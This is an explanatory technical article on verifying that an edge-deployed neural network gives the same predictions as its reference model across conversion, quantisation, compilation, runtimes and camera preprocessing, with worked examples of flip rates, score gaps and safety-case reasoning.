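# Checking that an on-device AI model predicts the same on its target hardware and software

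## Why a tested model can behave differently in the product

Edge AI means running a trained AI model on the device that uses its output, such as a phone, car, drone or patient monitor, rather than on a remote server. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (Muthu, 2026) gives the usual reasons for doing this on industrial machines: answers arrive sooner, the device depends less on its network connection, and sensitive data stay near the machine that produced them.

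Engineers usually train and test a neural network on workstations or servers, then translate, compress and compile it for a smaller chip. The reference model is the trained model as they tested it, the deployed model is the version in the product, and the target device is the hardware that runs the deployed model. The execution environment consists of the camera image processing, the file format, the compiler, the software that runs the model, the drivers and the processor. Nearly all of these differ between the reference model and the deployed model. A new execution environment can change a model's outputs even without retraining, so test results from the old environment may not describe the product.

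### Class scores and the label

An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to compute a number, called a raw score, for each class. ResNet-50, a widely used network and the example here, has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For a class with raw score z, it divides e^z by the sum of e^z over all classes. This leaves the order of the classes unchanged. The software reports the class with the highest score as the label and usually discards the rest, including the score gap, which is the difference between the two highest scores.

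When a model's top two scores are close, a small change in them can change the label. Rane (2026) compared ResNet-50 before and after conversion for use on devices in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*. On one photograph, the reference model gave golden retriever 0.14 and cocker spaniel 0.12, so the label was golden retriever. After conversion to 8-bit numbers with the documented recipe for LiteRT, Google's software for running models on phones, golden retriever scored 0.12 and cocker spaniel 0.16, so the label became cocker spaniel. A shift of a few hundredths in the scores (a numerical deviation) had changed the label (a prediction flip). This photograph was the median case among 74 such flips from the same conversion.

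### Rounding and the order of addition

Some deviation is unavoidable because computers do arithmetic with a limited number of digits. Training commonly uses single-precision floating-point numbers, which take 32 bits each and hold about seven significant decimal digits. After each addition or multiplication, the processor rounds the result to a number it can store, so the result of a long sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added.

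Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, use an imaginary computer that keeps one significant digit to show that grouping the same calculation differently can change its result. The computer can store every whole number up to 10, but only multiples of ten between 10 and 100. If it calculates 7 + 4 − 5 from left to right, it rounds 7 + 4 from 11 to 10, then subtracts 5 to get 5. If it calculates 4 − 5 first, it gets −1, and 7 − 1 gives the correct answer, 6.

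A neural network mostly computes such sums. Much of ResNet-50 is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the image. In the network's last stage, a single output of a three-by-three convolution adds up 4,608 products. Processors speed this up by keeping several running totals side by side and combining them at the end. A 128-bit register holds four single-precision totals and a 512-bit register holds sixteen, so chips with different register sizes round at different points. Software libraries also contain several methods for computing the same convolution. One of them, Winograd convolution, saves multiplications by first transforming the inputs and the weights, which adds its own rounding errors. PyTorch is the most popular training framework, and its developers' note *Numerical accuracy* (2026) does not guarantee bit-exact results (results identical in every bit) across releases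 or platforms. It warns that a CPU and a GPU can differ even on identical inputs.

The difference between two raw scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their softmax values, so in the dog example golden retriever led cocker spaniel by ln(0.14/0.12), or about 0.15. The label could change only if at least one raw score moved by more than half that lead, about 0.08. In 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision, across five models, Rane measured no raw-score deviation larger than 0.0045, so rounding on that scale could not have changed this label. It could change the label of an image whose top two raw scores are within 0.009 of each other, though none of the 7,854 test images changed label under those conversions. The 8-bit conversion made much larger changes.

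### From the trained model to the device

**Export** turns the model's program, usually written in Python, and its trained weights into a graph, a fixed list of operations with the weights attached. ExecuTorch, Meta's software for running PyTorch models on devices, also breaks complicated operations down into a set of fewer than 300 basic ones. Many teams write the graph into ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026) describes as the common starting point for all the device-specific tools. Translating a model from one framework or format to another is called conversion, and it can slightly change what an operation means. Nachin, Desai and colleagues (2026) write in *ExecuTorch* that pipelines with a separate conversion step often lead to numerical mismatches. They are promoting a product that avoids that step, but they specifically point out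 that a model PyTorch trained to tolerate low-precision numbers may not carry over faithfully to ONNX's rules for such numbers.

**Graph optimisation.** Graph optimisation rewrites a model's graph to make it shorter or faster. The documentation of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running ONNX files, lists the rewrites. Constant folding computes in advance whatever does not depend on the input. Fusion merges neighbouring operations, such as a convolution and the batch normalisation after it, which multiplies each result by a constant s and adds another constant. The fused version multiplies the weights by s beforehand. The documentation classes this rewrite as preserving the meaning of the graph, which is true in exact arithmetic because s × (w · x) equals (s × w) · x. On a real processor, however, the fused version rounds at different points, so its results can differ from the original's.

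A few rewrites replace a calculation with a mathematical approximation. For two of these, used to speed up language models, ONNX Runtime reports an almost unchanged score on a question-answering test (87.05 against 87.03), but this average doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Other rewrites rearrange data in memory to suit a particular family of processors, and the saved file then runs only on compatible hardware.

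**Quantisation** stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits, typically replacing 32-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers and a scale factor. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so almost every number in the network changes slightly. The tool estimates the range of each layer's values from sample images, so the output also depends on those images. Quantisation makes the largest intended change to the arithmetic of any stage. In Rane's image tests, every 8-bit recipe that kept the overall accuracy still changed more than 1% of the predicted labels, while the full-precision conversions changed none.

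**Compilation.** The compiler turns the graph into code for one kind of processor. *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026) divides the work into a front end that reads the model into an internal representation, a middle end that fuses operations and adjusts memory layout and precision, and a back end that maps the result onto the hardware. The implementation chosen for each operation can change during this process. TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for its own processors, chooses by timing the candidates. When two are about equally fast, according to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, random variation in the machine's load can determine which is chosen, and the candidates typically add their numbers in different orders. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds* therefore warns that two builds from the same file will typically not give bit-exact results. NVIDIA offers a cache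 that records the choices so that engineers can repeat them. Without such a record, engineers cannot assume that a test result for one build holds for the next.

**Runtime.** On the device, a program called the runtime loads the compiled model, feeds it the input and carries out the operations. It may send parts of the graph to a graphics chip or an AI accelerator through plug-ins, called delegates in LiteRT. Delegates usually compute at a different precision from the CPU, and TensorFlow's *LiteRT Delegates* describes the resulting loss of accuracy as usually minor. According to Google's guide, if the graphics chip does not support an operation, that part of the graph runs on the CPU, so one model can be split between two processors.

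A runtime can also fail to apply a requested setting without reporting an error. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, requested a library of fast routines on a Raspberry Pi. The runtime accepted the request but ran every test on its ordinary CPU code. Anyone who logged only the requested setting would have recorded the wrong execution environment. In a build where the switch did work, it changed the output numbers of a small 32-bit classifier on all 1,000 test images but didn't change any of the labels.

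**Processor.** The processor's register width, number of cores and supported number formats affect how sums are grouped and rounded. Schlögl and colleagues ran one model on one input across 75 hardware platforms and got up to 26 different outputs, though the predicted label rarely changed.

The product's behaviour also depends on the software around the model. This software scales and crops the camera image before the model runs, then compares the model's scores with thresholds and triggers an action. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) recommends giving the whole chain a single version number, including preprocessing constants, quantisation settings and thresholds, because a small change in preprocessing or a threshold can noticeably change how the device behaves.

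### The premise that tests leave open

In regulated industries a developer often has to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. Where the evidence comes from testing a model before deployment, the core of the argument runs like this:

1. Tests show that the reference model meets its safety requirements.
2. The product runs the deployed model, in a different execution environment.
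3. The deployed model agrees with the reference model closely enough that every safety requirement still holds.
4. Therefore the deployed model meets its safety requirements.

The conclusion follows from the first two lines only if line 3 also holds. Adding images to the test set, however many, strengthens line 1 but not line 3. Line 3 requires the deviation from the reference model to stay within an error budget, which is the largest deviation at which every safety requirement is still met. It does not require bit-exact outputs, a condition that most products would fail.

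*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in AMLAS, its method for building safety cases. Developers who follow AMLAS must argue that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the operational one, and that no difference between the assumed and actual hardware or software compromises the safety requirements. In the paper's worked example, a team uses TensorFlow to develop a road-sign detector for a self-driving car, but the car's computer needs the lighter TensorFlow Lite (now called LiteRT), which stores the weights at lower precision. The example's remedy is to rerun the verification tests on the car's hardware.

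Testing the deployed model directly makes comparing it with the original model unnecessary for those tests. Ashmore and Sharp (2020), in *Assurance Argument Elements for Off-the-Shelf, Complex Computational Hardware*, proposed running every training, test and verification sample through the operational software on the target device. They conceded that this may be impractical, so engineers may have to choose a subset carefully, and that it can reveal differences only near the end of a project, when they are expensive to fix. They suggest trying simple models on the target early on. Rerunning tests also doesn't show that other kinds of evidence apply to the deployed model. For example, a mathematical proof that small changes to an image cannot alter its label applies to a formal model of the network, and AMLAS calls for a separate argument that this formal model represents the real network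 and its operating environment.

Three related problems need separate arguments. Operating conditions can change, as when a detector tested in clear weather is used in fog. An attacker can deliberately alter an input so that the model mislabels it. Hardware can also fail at random, because radiation, unstable voltage or ageing can flip individual bits in a chip's memory. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) studies this risk. Line 3 can fail without any of these problems, on an ordinary input and with every component working as its maker intended.

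Studies seem to disagree about how often conversion changes a model's predictions. *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations* (Louloudakis, 2025) found that image classifiers typically gave the same labels across different graphics chips and compiler settings, but not after conversion from one framework to another. Rane's full-precision conversions, however, changed no labels. The set-ups may explain part of the difference. Some of the faults that Louloudakis traced in converted models were mistakes in input processing, which Rane avoided by preparing each image once and giving every runtime the same numbers.

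Results for image classifiers may not carry over to other models either. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) ran identical files of two small language models on a Mac and on a Qualcomm board of the kind a drone might carry. The models answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions about what the drone should do next. Overall accuracy was similar on both machines, but some individual answers differed, and the differences were reproducible. The runtime builds differed as well as the chips, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible, but deploying a model in a product also changes both at once.

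The same team also tried to move four models of another type to the board. These models return a probability for each option. The team would trust a conversion only if it reproduced the original model's probabilities on a fixed set of inputs, which amounts to testing line 3 directly. Only one of the four answered questions on the board, and it failed its first probability check.

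## Deciding which changes in prediction matter

Engineers usually compare a deployed model with its reference model by differential testing, which means running the same inputs through both and examining where the outputs differ. They almost always find differences, most of which are harmless. They then have to reduce thousands of differences to a few numbers and decide whether the differences threaten a safety requirement. Five measures are in common use.

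| Measure | How to compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | The deployed model's share of correct labels minus the reference model's | Opposite changes that cancel out |
| Flip rate | Share of inputs whose label differs between the two models | How harmful each flip is, and changes in confidence |
| Right-to-wrong flip rate | Share of inputs that the reference model labels correctly and the deployed model labels wrongly | A wrong label giving way to a more dangerous wrong label |
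| Largest output deviation | The biggest difference in any score on any test input | How close that input was to changing label |
| Agreement within tolerance | Share of outputs that differ by less than a preset limit | Flips caused by differences below the limit |

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Accuracy is a common acceptance test. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules of an industry speed comparison that more than 30 organisations helped to design. A submitted version of ResNet-50 had to reach 99% of the 32-bit model's accuracy of 76.456%, so it could lose about three quarters of a percentage point. Such a target limits the loss in overall accuracy but does not limit how many individual predictions change.

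Suppose a test set has 10,000 images. After conversion, 300 predictions go from right to wrong and another 300 go from wrong to right. Accuracy is unchanged, but 600 predicted labels, or 6%, are different. The flip rate is higher if any predictions also moved from one wrong label to another.

Rane's results for ResNet-50 follow this pattern. ONNX Runtime's 8-bit conversion corrected 102 of the reference model's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Accuracy fell by only 12 images in 7,854, or 0.15 percentage points, but 4.07% of the labels changed. That is about 320 images, so roughly a hundred must have gone from one wrong label to another. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found the same thing in a language model that picks one option from a fixed list. When a 4-bit version answered 31,275 questions, the number of correct answers changed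 by only six, but 436 answers got worse.

Gains and losses nearly balance even though a right answer can go wrong in several ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on multiple-choice tests of language models. A model's top two options tend to be closer together when its answer is wrong, so its wrong answers change more often. In one 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Across six quantisation methods, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

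Comparing accuracy is still worthwhile because it catches conversions that break a model outright. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) sent an 8-bit ResNet-50 file to a Qualcomm AI chip, which ignored the file's scale factors. The model compiled and ran without an error message, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%.

### Which flips to count

Studies define a flip differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. Rane counts every changed label. Dutta and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong, and report that including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise their multiple-choice figures by 20–40%. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) calls an image unstable only if at least one phone labels it correctly and another does not. Counting every change doesn't require knowing the correct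 answers, so a manufacturer can do it on unlabelled recordings from the field.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the right-to-wrong measure the negative flip rate and defines it as the fraction of all inputs that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. In the example of 10,000 images, it is 3%. This measure counts only new errors, but it treats all wrong labels as equally bad. If a car's reference model mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and the deployed model mistakes the same pedestrian for a plastic bag, the negative flip rate does not change, although the car may now fail to brake. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar objection to standard scores for object detectors and proposes weighting each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision.

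A flip rate also needs a baseline, because some software does not reproduce its own answers. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted a server program with identical settings, up to 22 of 2,400 answers changed, or 0.92%. Another program gave bit-exact results after every restart. The 8-bit versions of their models changed between 0.88% and 2.12% of answers, so at the lower end quantisation changed no more answers than a restart could. They tested large language models on a desktop AI computer, and a phone or vehicle runtime may be steadier. Running the reference model twice and the deployed model twice will show whether it is.

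### The size of a deviation

The largest output deviation is easy to compute but hard to interpret without the score gap. Schlögl and colleagues illustrate this with a clothing classifier. On one image, an AMD processor and two Intel processors all gave the label "shirt" with a confidence of 0.987, and their confidences differed only in the eighth decimal place. On another image, the Intel processors gave "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, and the AMD processor gave "coat" with 0.49999996. A deviation of less than one millionth changed the label because the two classes were almost tied. An untested input may also produce a larger deviation than any found in the test.

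Engineers often set a tolerance instead. Two outputs a and b agree if

|a − b| ≤ A + R × |b|

where A is the absolute tolerance and R the relative tolerance. The relative part allows larger numbers to have larger rounding errors, and the absolute part stops the limit from shrinking to nothing when b is near zero. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, took this formula from the test suites of TensorFlow and PyTorch and used A = 0.0005 and R = 0.0001. An output of 10 may then differ by 0.0015, and an output near zero by 0.0005.

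Researchers built 100,000 artificial models from pieces of real ones and ran them on random inputs, with an NVIDIA processor as the baseline. Outputs matched the baseline in 99.8% of cases on AMD's processor, 99.6% on Intel's, 95% on Huawei's and 86% on a Mac. These figures helped the researchers find faulty operations in each maker's software. They aren't estimates of how often a real product's labels would change, because the models were artificial and the inputs random.

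A tolerance check also cannot detect a mistake whose effect is as small as legitimate rounding. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, inserted five kinds of plausible arithmetic mistake into the step that converts an 8-bit layer's whole-number sums back to floating-point numbers. Four of the five passed every check in all 4,704 trials. Each mistake moved an output by at most one step, to the next number the format can store, and the tolerance had to allow one step because correct implementations can differ by that much. Passing such a check shows that the differences are small, but not that the two implementations are equally correct or that every label is the same.

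### When a deviation cannot change the label

The golden retriever could lose its label only if some raw score moved by more than half its lead. The same reasoning gives a condition for any classifier. Let z₁ be the reference model's highest score for an input and z₂ its second highest. Suppose that no score in the deployed model differs from its reference value by more than e. In the worst case the leading score falls to z₁ − e and its nearest rival rises to z₂ + e. The leader stays ahead if

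z₁ − e > z₂ + e, which is the same as z₁ − z₂ > 2e.

All other classes start at or below z₂, so they cannot overtake the top class either, and the label holds whenever the score gap exceeds 2e. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) applies the same reasoning to quantised models. If the product compares a single score with a fixed threshold, only the score can change, so the decision holds whenever the score is more than e from the threshold.

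The condition gives engineers an upper limit on the number of flips: the number of test inputs whose score gap is 2e or less. No other input can change label, and engineers can count these inputs using the reference model alone. The gap and e must both be raw scores or both be softmax values. The actual number of flips is usually lower, because a flip requires the top two scores to move towards each other, and a shift that raises every score equally leaves the label the same.

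The condition is a guarantee only if e is a true limit on the deviation for every input the product will receive. The largest deviation found in a test is not such a limit. For 8-bit models, a true limit may also be so large that few inputs have a wide enough gap to meet the condition.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) replaces the worst case with a probability. It studies reward models, which score two texts and choose the better one, and treats the change in the score gap as normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The probability that the choice flips is Φ(−gap/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% for an exact tie, about 16% for a gap of one σ and about 2% for a gap of two. In 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had a gap below two σ. The formula worked less well for language models that act as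 judges. Where it was least accurate, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, some of them with gaps of three to five σ. The formula is useful for choosing test inputs, but a safety case should not depend on it alone.

### Testing near-ties on purpose

Most random inputs have a wide score gap, so testing them is an inefficient way to find flips. Rane used only the reference model to pick the 200 images with the smallest gaps from a pool of 2,000 training images. LiteRT's 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50 changed the predicted label for 51 of those images, but for only 10 in a random set of 200.

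Rane then tried flagging any converted model that changed even one of the 200 labels. This rule flagged all 40 image-model builds with a flip rate of at least 0.5% on the full test set, and none of the 27 full-precision builds that changed no labels. With 200 randomly chosen images instead, it missed two of the 40. A team can run a check this small every time it rebuilds the model.

The 200 near-ties cannot be used to estimate how often flips will happen in use. One conversion flipped about 25% of them but only 2.4% of the full test set. Small gaps predicted flips well only in conversions that kept the model's accuracy, because conversions that damaged the model also changed many confident answers. A test plan therefore needs a random sample as well as the near-ties.

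### How many inputs a flip-rate claim needs

A test with no flips does not prove that the flip rate is zero. If the true flip rate is p, the probability of seeing no flips in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to exp(−pn), so the limit is about −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

A team therefore needs about 30,000 inputs with no flips to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs flip. If one input flips, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 47,000 inputs to support the same claim. Rane's 7,854 images without a flip give an upper limit of 0.04%, or about 1 in 2,600. Blagojevich and Sunderland give an upper limit of 0.15% for no flips in 2,400 answers, slightly more than 3/n, because they use a two-sided interval.

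The calculation assumes the inputs are independent. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer independent inputs. The inputs must also resemble those in use, or the measured flip rate may be wrong. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) converted a text model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. This changed 2.2% of its answers on unfamiliar questions from public tests, about eleven times the 0.2% it changed on questions like those in its training data.

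Even a low flip rate can produce frequent flips. At 30 frames per second, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about eleven flips an hour. Whether any of them is dangerous depends on the rest of the product.

### How a flip becomes a hazard

**Alarm thresholds.** Many products act when a score crosses a threshold, whatever the top label is. A patient monitor might sound an alarm when its score for an abnormal heartbeat exceeds 0.8. If the reference model gives 0.801 and the deployed model gives 0.799, the deployed model doesn't trigger the alarm, even though "abnormal" is the top label in both. A flip rate based on labels would leave out this case, so engineers should count changes at the thresholds the product uses.

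*On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (2026) measured such changes in software that decides whether a voice belongs to a given person. In one network reduced to 2 bits, which is far more drastic than the usual 8, about 24% of the decisions within 0.01 of the threshold changed from correct to incorrect. These errors were rarer further from the threshold.

**Averaging over video frames.** A system that combines several frames can tolerate an isolated flip. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) simulated hardware faults in driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Several weeks of experiments with 5,000 random faults produced no safety hazard. The software recalculated its commands 60 to 100 times a second and smoothed both its sensor data and its controls, and most moments of driving left some room for error. The team then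 used a statistical model to pick the worst combinations of fault and moment. Of the 561 faults it picked, 460 caused a hazard, all in 68 of 7,200 scenes. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) likewise finds that faults injected at random times mostly miss the dangerous moments.

These results are only partly reassuring about conversion. A random hardware fault may last for one frame, but a conversion changes the model permanently. An object with a small score gap in one frame will probably have a small gap in the next, so its label may flip again.

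Suppose a system takes a majority vote over five frames, and each frame's prediction has a 1% chance of flipping from right to wrong. If the flips are independent, the chance that three or more frames flip is about 1 in 100,000. If all five frames flip together, the chance is 1 in 100. Engineers can check which case is closer by replaying recorded video through both models and measuring how long each run of flips lasts.

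**Backup computers.** Safety-critical vehicles often have a second computer to check the first. Shin, of the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 file on several processors. Two processors that used the same integer arithmetic routines gave the same label on all 1,000 test images. Pairs with different routines agreed on 958 to 965 images, although overall accuracy stayed about the same. Two computers with different routines may therefore disagree on about 4% of images even when neither is faulty, so the vehicle needs a rule for handling disagreements.

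Using the same runtime in both channels removes these disagreements, but it also removes some of the protection, because comparing the channels can't reveal an error that both make. Rane found that ExecuTorch and LiteRT, which use similar arithmetic routines, flipped the predictions for many of the same images. About 150 images flipped in both, 31.8 times as many as would be expected if the flips were independent.

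Some systems use an uncertainty monitor, which hands control to a person or a fallback program when the model's confidence is low. Engineers choose the confidence cut-off by checking how confidence relates to accuracy, usually on the development machine. Converting the model for the target device can change that relationship even if few predicted labels change.

Khan and Tiwari removed six layers from their text model, and only 0.9% of its answers to familiar questions changed. But its calibration error, the average difference between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, rose from 5.9% to 39.2%, so a monitor tuned on the original model would no longer have worked as intended. Dividing all the raw scores by one fitted number brought the error down to 3.6%. The example shows that a low flip rate is not evidence that a monitor still works. It does not show how far a converted model's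 confidence will drift, because removing layers is a much bigger change than ordinary conversion.

### What driving tests show

A model that steers a vehicle affects its own future inputs, because each steering command changes the next camera image. Comparing outputs on recorded images misses this effect. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) therefore let each converted model drive in a simulator. Their network receives 29 numbers describing the lane, pedestrians and stop signs, and returns a speed and a turning rate. They removed about 92% of its weights and retrained it until it again passed all five driving tasks, with eight runs per task.

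This smaller network still passed all five tasks after conversion to 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit version stopped correctly at the stop line but then never moved again, and it finished only three of eight runs on the stop-sign task. Another 8-bit version, trained to tolerate low precision, drove through the stop line in four of eight runs. The original, larger network passed every task in 8 bits. The failures thus came from combining a small network with 8-bit arithmetic, and they appeared only in the two tasks that required the car to stop and start again.

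The team also measured how closely each version reproduced the original network's commands. By that measure, the version that ran the stop line did better than the one that froze, and the larger 8-bit network would have failed even though it drove well. This is the best evidence here that an error budget should be based on what the vehicle must do, not on output closeness alone. The evidence comes from one network with 6,210 weights in one small-scale simulator, so the result may not carry over to full-size driving systems.

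*FlashDrive* (2026) reports a better outcome from speeding up a larger driving model. In 100 simulated clips, the original and the faster version made the same progress along their routes. The faster version strayed further from the recorded path at its worst point, 22.4 metres against 20.0, but kept closer to the recorded timing. The paper concludes that the speed-up does not appear to compromise safety. But 100 clips are too few to rule out rare failures. Even if there were no failures, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3% of clips.

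Unstable labels contributed to a fatal self-driving car crash cited in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025). The car's software labelled a pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and its prediction of the pedestrian's path changed with the label. The paper does not link these changes to a difference between the development machine and the car's computer.

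None of these studies searched accident reports, recall notices or medical-device records for harm caused by running a model on different hardware or software. They show how such harm could happen, but not whether it has or how often. Their evidence about hazards comes from driving, not medicine.

Such cases would be hard to recognise even in good records. Investigators cannot tell from a report that a device mislabelled an input whether the trained model or its conversion was at fault. To find out, they would need the exact input and a working copy of the reference model. If the reference model labels that input correctly, they have reason to examine the execution environment.

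## Checking the camera and input processing

The execution environment starts with the camera, because even a perfectly converted model can give different answers if it receives different input values. Rane's comparison left out input processing, but a product has to prepare its own images, usually with different software from the training machine's. Muthu therefore counts the camera driver as part of the inference path.

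### From light to numbers

A camera sensor produces raw brightness readings. The image signal processor (ISP) turns them into a picture by filling in the colours that each sensor pixel did not measure, correcting for the lens and removing noise. Manufacturers tune this processing differently, and Cidon and colleagues cite reports that even phones of the same model can contain different ISPs. *Perceiving Better Moments* (2026), a paper on enhancing phone photos, describes training a separate model for each device as common industry practice.

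The phone then usually compresses the picture, for example as a JPEG file, and the software has to decode it. Decoders produce slightly different pixel values, partly because some use a faster, less exact version of the calculation that turns JPEG's stored frequencies back into pixels. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) compares the speed of eight current input pipelines, which between them use five different decoders. Small devices often have their own decoder, such as the dedicated JPEG unit on NVIDIA's Jetson boards. Chen, Alnaasan and colleagues recommend using this unit for speed in *Accelerating Data Preprocessing for Efficient Vision Model Inference on Jetson Edge Device* (2026).

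Next, the software shrinks the image to the model's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest original pixel, bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of four, and area averaging uses all the pixels that the new one covers. Results can differ even within one library. PyTorch's *Resize*, a documentation page for an older release, warns that the output differs between two image types because only one gets antialiasing, which smooths fine detail before shrinking. It advises developers to use the same type in training and in the product.

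Finally, the software arranges the colour channels in the order the model needs and rescales the pixel values. For example, a dark grey pixel might have the value 64 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). One common convention divides by 255, so the pixel becomes 0.251 and all values lie between 0 and 1. Another divides by 127.5 and subtracts 1, so the same pixel becomes −0.498 and all values lie between −1 and 1.

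Suppose a developer trained the model with the second convention, but the app uses the first. The model receives 0.251, which under the second convention represents a brightness of (0.251 + 1) × 127.5, or about 160. The dark grey pixel becomes light grey, black becomes mid-grey and white stays white, so the whole picture looks washed out. The software reports no error because 0.251 is valid under both conventions.

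This mistake is easy to make because popular models follow different conventions. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples from one model library: MobileNet takes pixel values from −1 to 1 with the red channel first, DenseNet takes values from 0 to 1, and VGG takes the blue channel first.

### Five phones photographing one screen

In an early study of how much a phone's image processing matters, Cidon and colleagues mounted five phones, including an iPhone XR, a Samsung Galaxy S10 and cheaper models, in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and the phones took 68,125 photos of it from five angles. A single copy of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, then labelled every photo. Accuracy was similar for all five phones, between 59% and 64%. But for 14–17% of the images, the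 model labelled at least one phone's photo correctly and another's incorrectly.

The team then varied one step at a time, using raw photos from the Samsung and the iPhone. Saving them at three JPEG quality settings made 7.6% of the images unstable in this sense, and saving them in four file formats made 9.66% unstable. No phone gave full access to its ISP, so the team processed the raw photos with two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, which made 14.11% unstable. These figures come from separate experiments and cannot be added together. The 14.11% figure shows how much image processing can matter, but not how much it contributed to the disagreement between the five phones.

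To test the effect of processors and operating systems, the team ran one set of stored photos on another five phones. Only 0.64% of the images were unstable. Input processing was again the cause, since two phones decoded the JPEG files into different pixels. The instability disappeared with PNG files, which lose no detail.

Some predictions would differ even on the same device. The Samsung took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart, without anyone touching it, and the model labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". Any comparison of cameras therefore needs repeated photos from the same camera as a baseline.

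### How much each step costs

*SysNoise* (2023) trained models with one decoder and one resizing method, then tested them with others. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point when the decoder changed, by 0.75 points on average and 1.7 at worst when the resizing method changed, and by 0.1 points when an extra colour conversion was added. Smaller networks were usually more sensitive. MCUNet, a network for microcontrollers with 320 KB of memory, lost 4 points on average and 9.3 at worst when the resizing method changed. In each case, the flip rate (the share of predictions that changed) must be at least as large as the drop in accuracy.

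The results for classifiers don't carry over to other tasks. Changing the decoder had almost no effect on object detectors, but changing the resizing method lowered one detector's mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection score, from 37.4 by up to 3.15 points. Qiu and colleagues saw a change of only 0.1% in their detectors, perhaps because they compared fewer resizing methods. *SysNoise* reports that changing either step lowered scores by less than 0.1 points in models that label every pixel of a street scene.

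### Measurements on medical and field devices

A preprocessing fault can look like a limitation of the hardware. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (Gao, Hart and Sullivan, 2026) applied a network trained on hospital ultrasound images to images from a $1,350 handheld probe. The probe's images are taller than they are wide, but the network takes wide images. Resizing them to fit squashed the baby's head by a factor of about 2.3 along one axis. The average error in head circumference was 49.45 mm, and every measurement was too small. Keeping the images' proportions and padding the empty space cut the error to 16.59 mm, and a second pass on a close crop of the head brought it to 16.12 mm.

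That is still far above the 2.34 mm error on hospital images, but the model does not account for all of the gap, because the correct values came from a scan on a different machine. Measured against a manual tracing of the same handheld image, the model's error was 10.48 mm. The study covered only 18 patients, so its estimates are rough.

In *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer*, Olivares, Castillo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate the cloudiness of water from Samsung photos taken in a box with fixed lighting. They also photographed 103 of the samples with a Huawei phone. Between 20 and 50 units of cloudiness, the average error was 19.1 on the Huawei and 2.6 on the Samsung, and the model underestimated every Huawei sample. Below 10 units, the errors were similar on both phones, so a test on fairly clear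 water alone would not have revealed the problem.

The team also found that the Huawei images entered the model rotated 90 degrees relative to the Samsung ones. Rotating them back reduced the overall error only from 6.98 to 6.46, so the rotation was not the main cause. The Samsung used manual exposure and the Huawei used automatic exposure, which may explain part of the remaining error.

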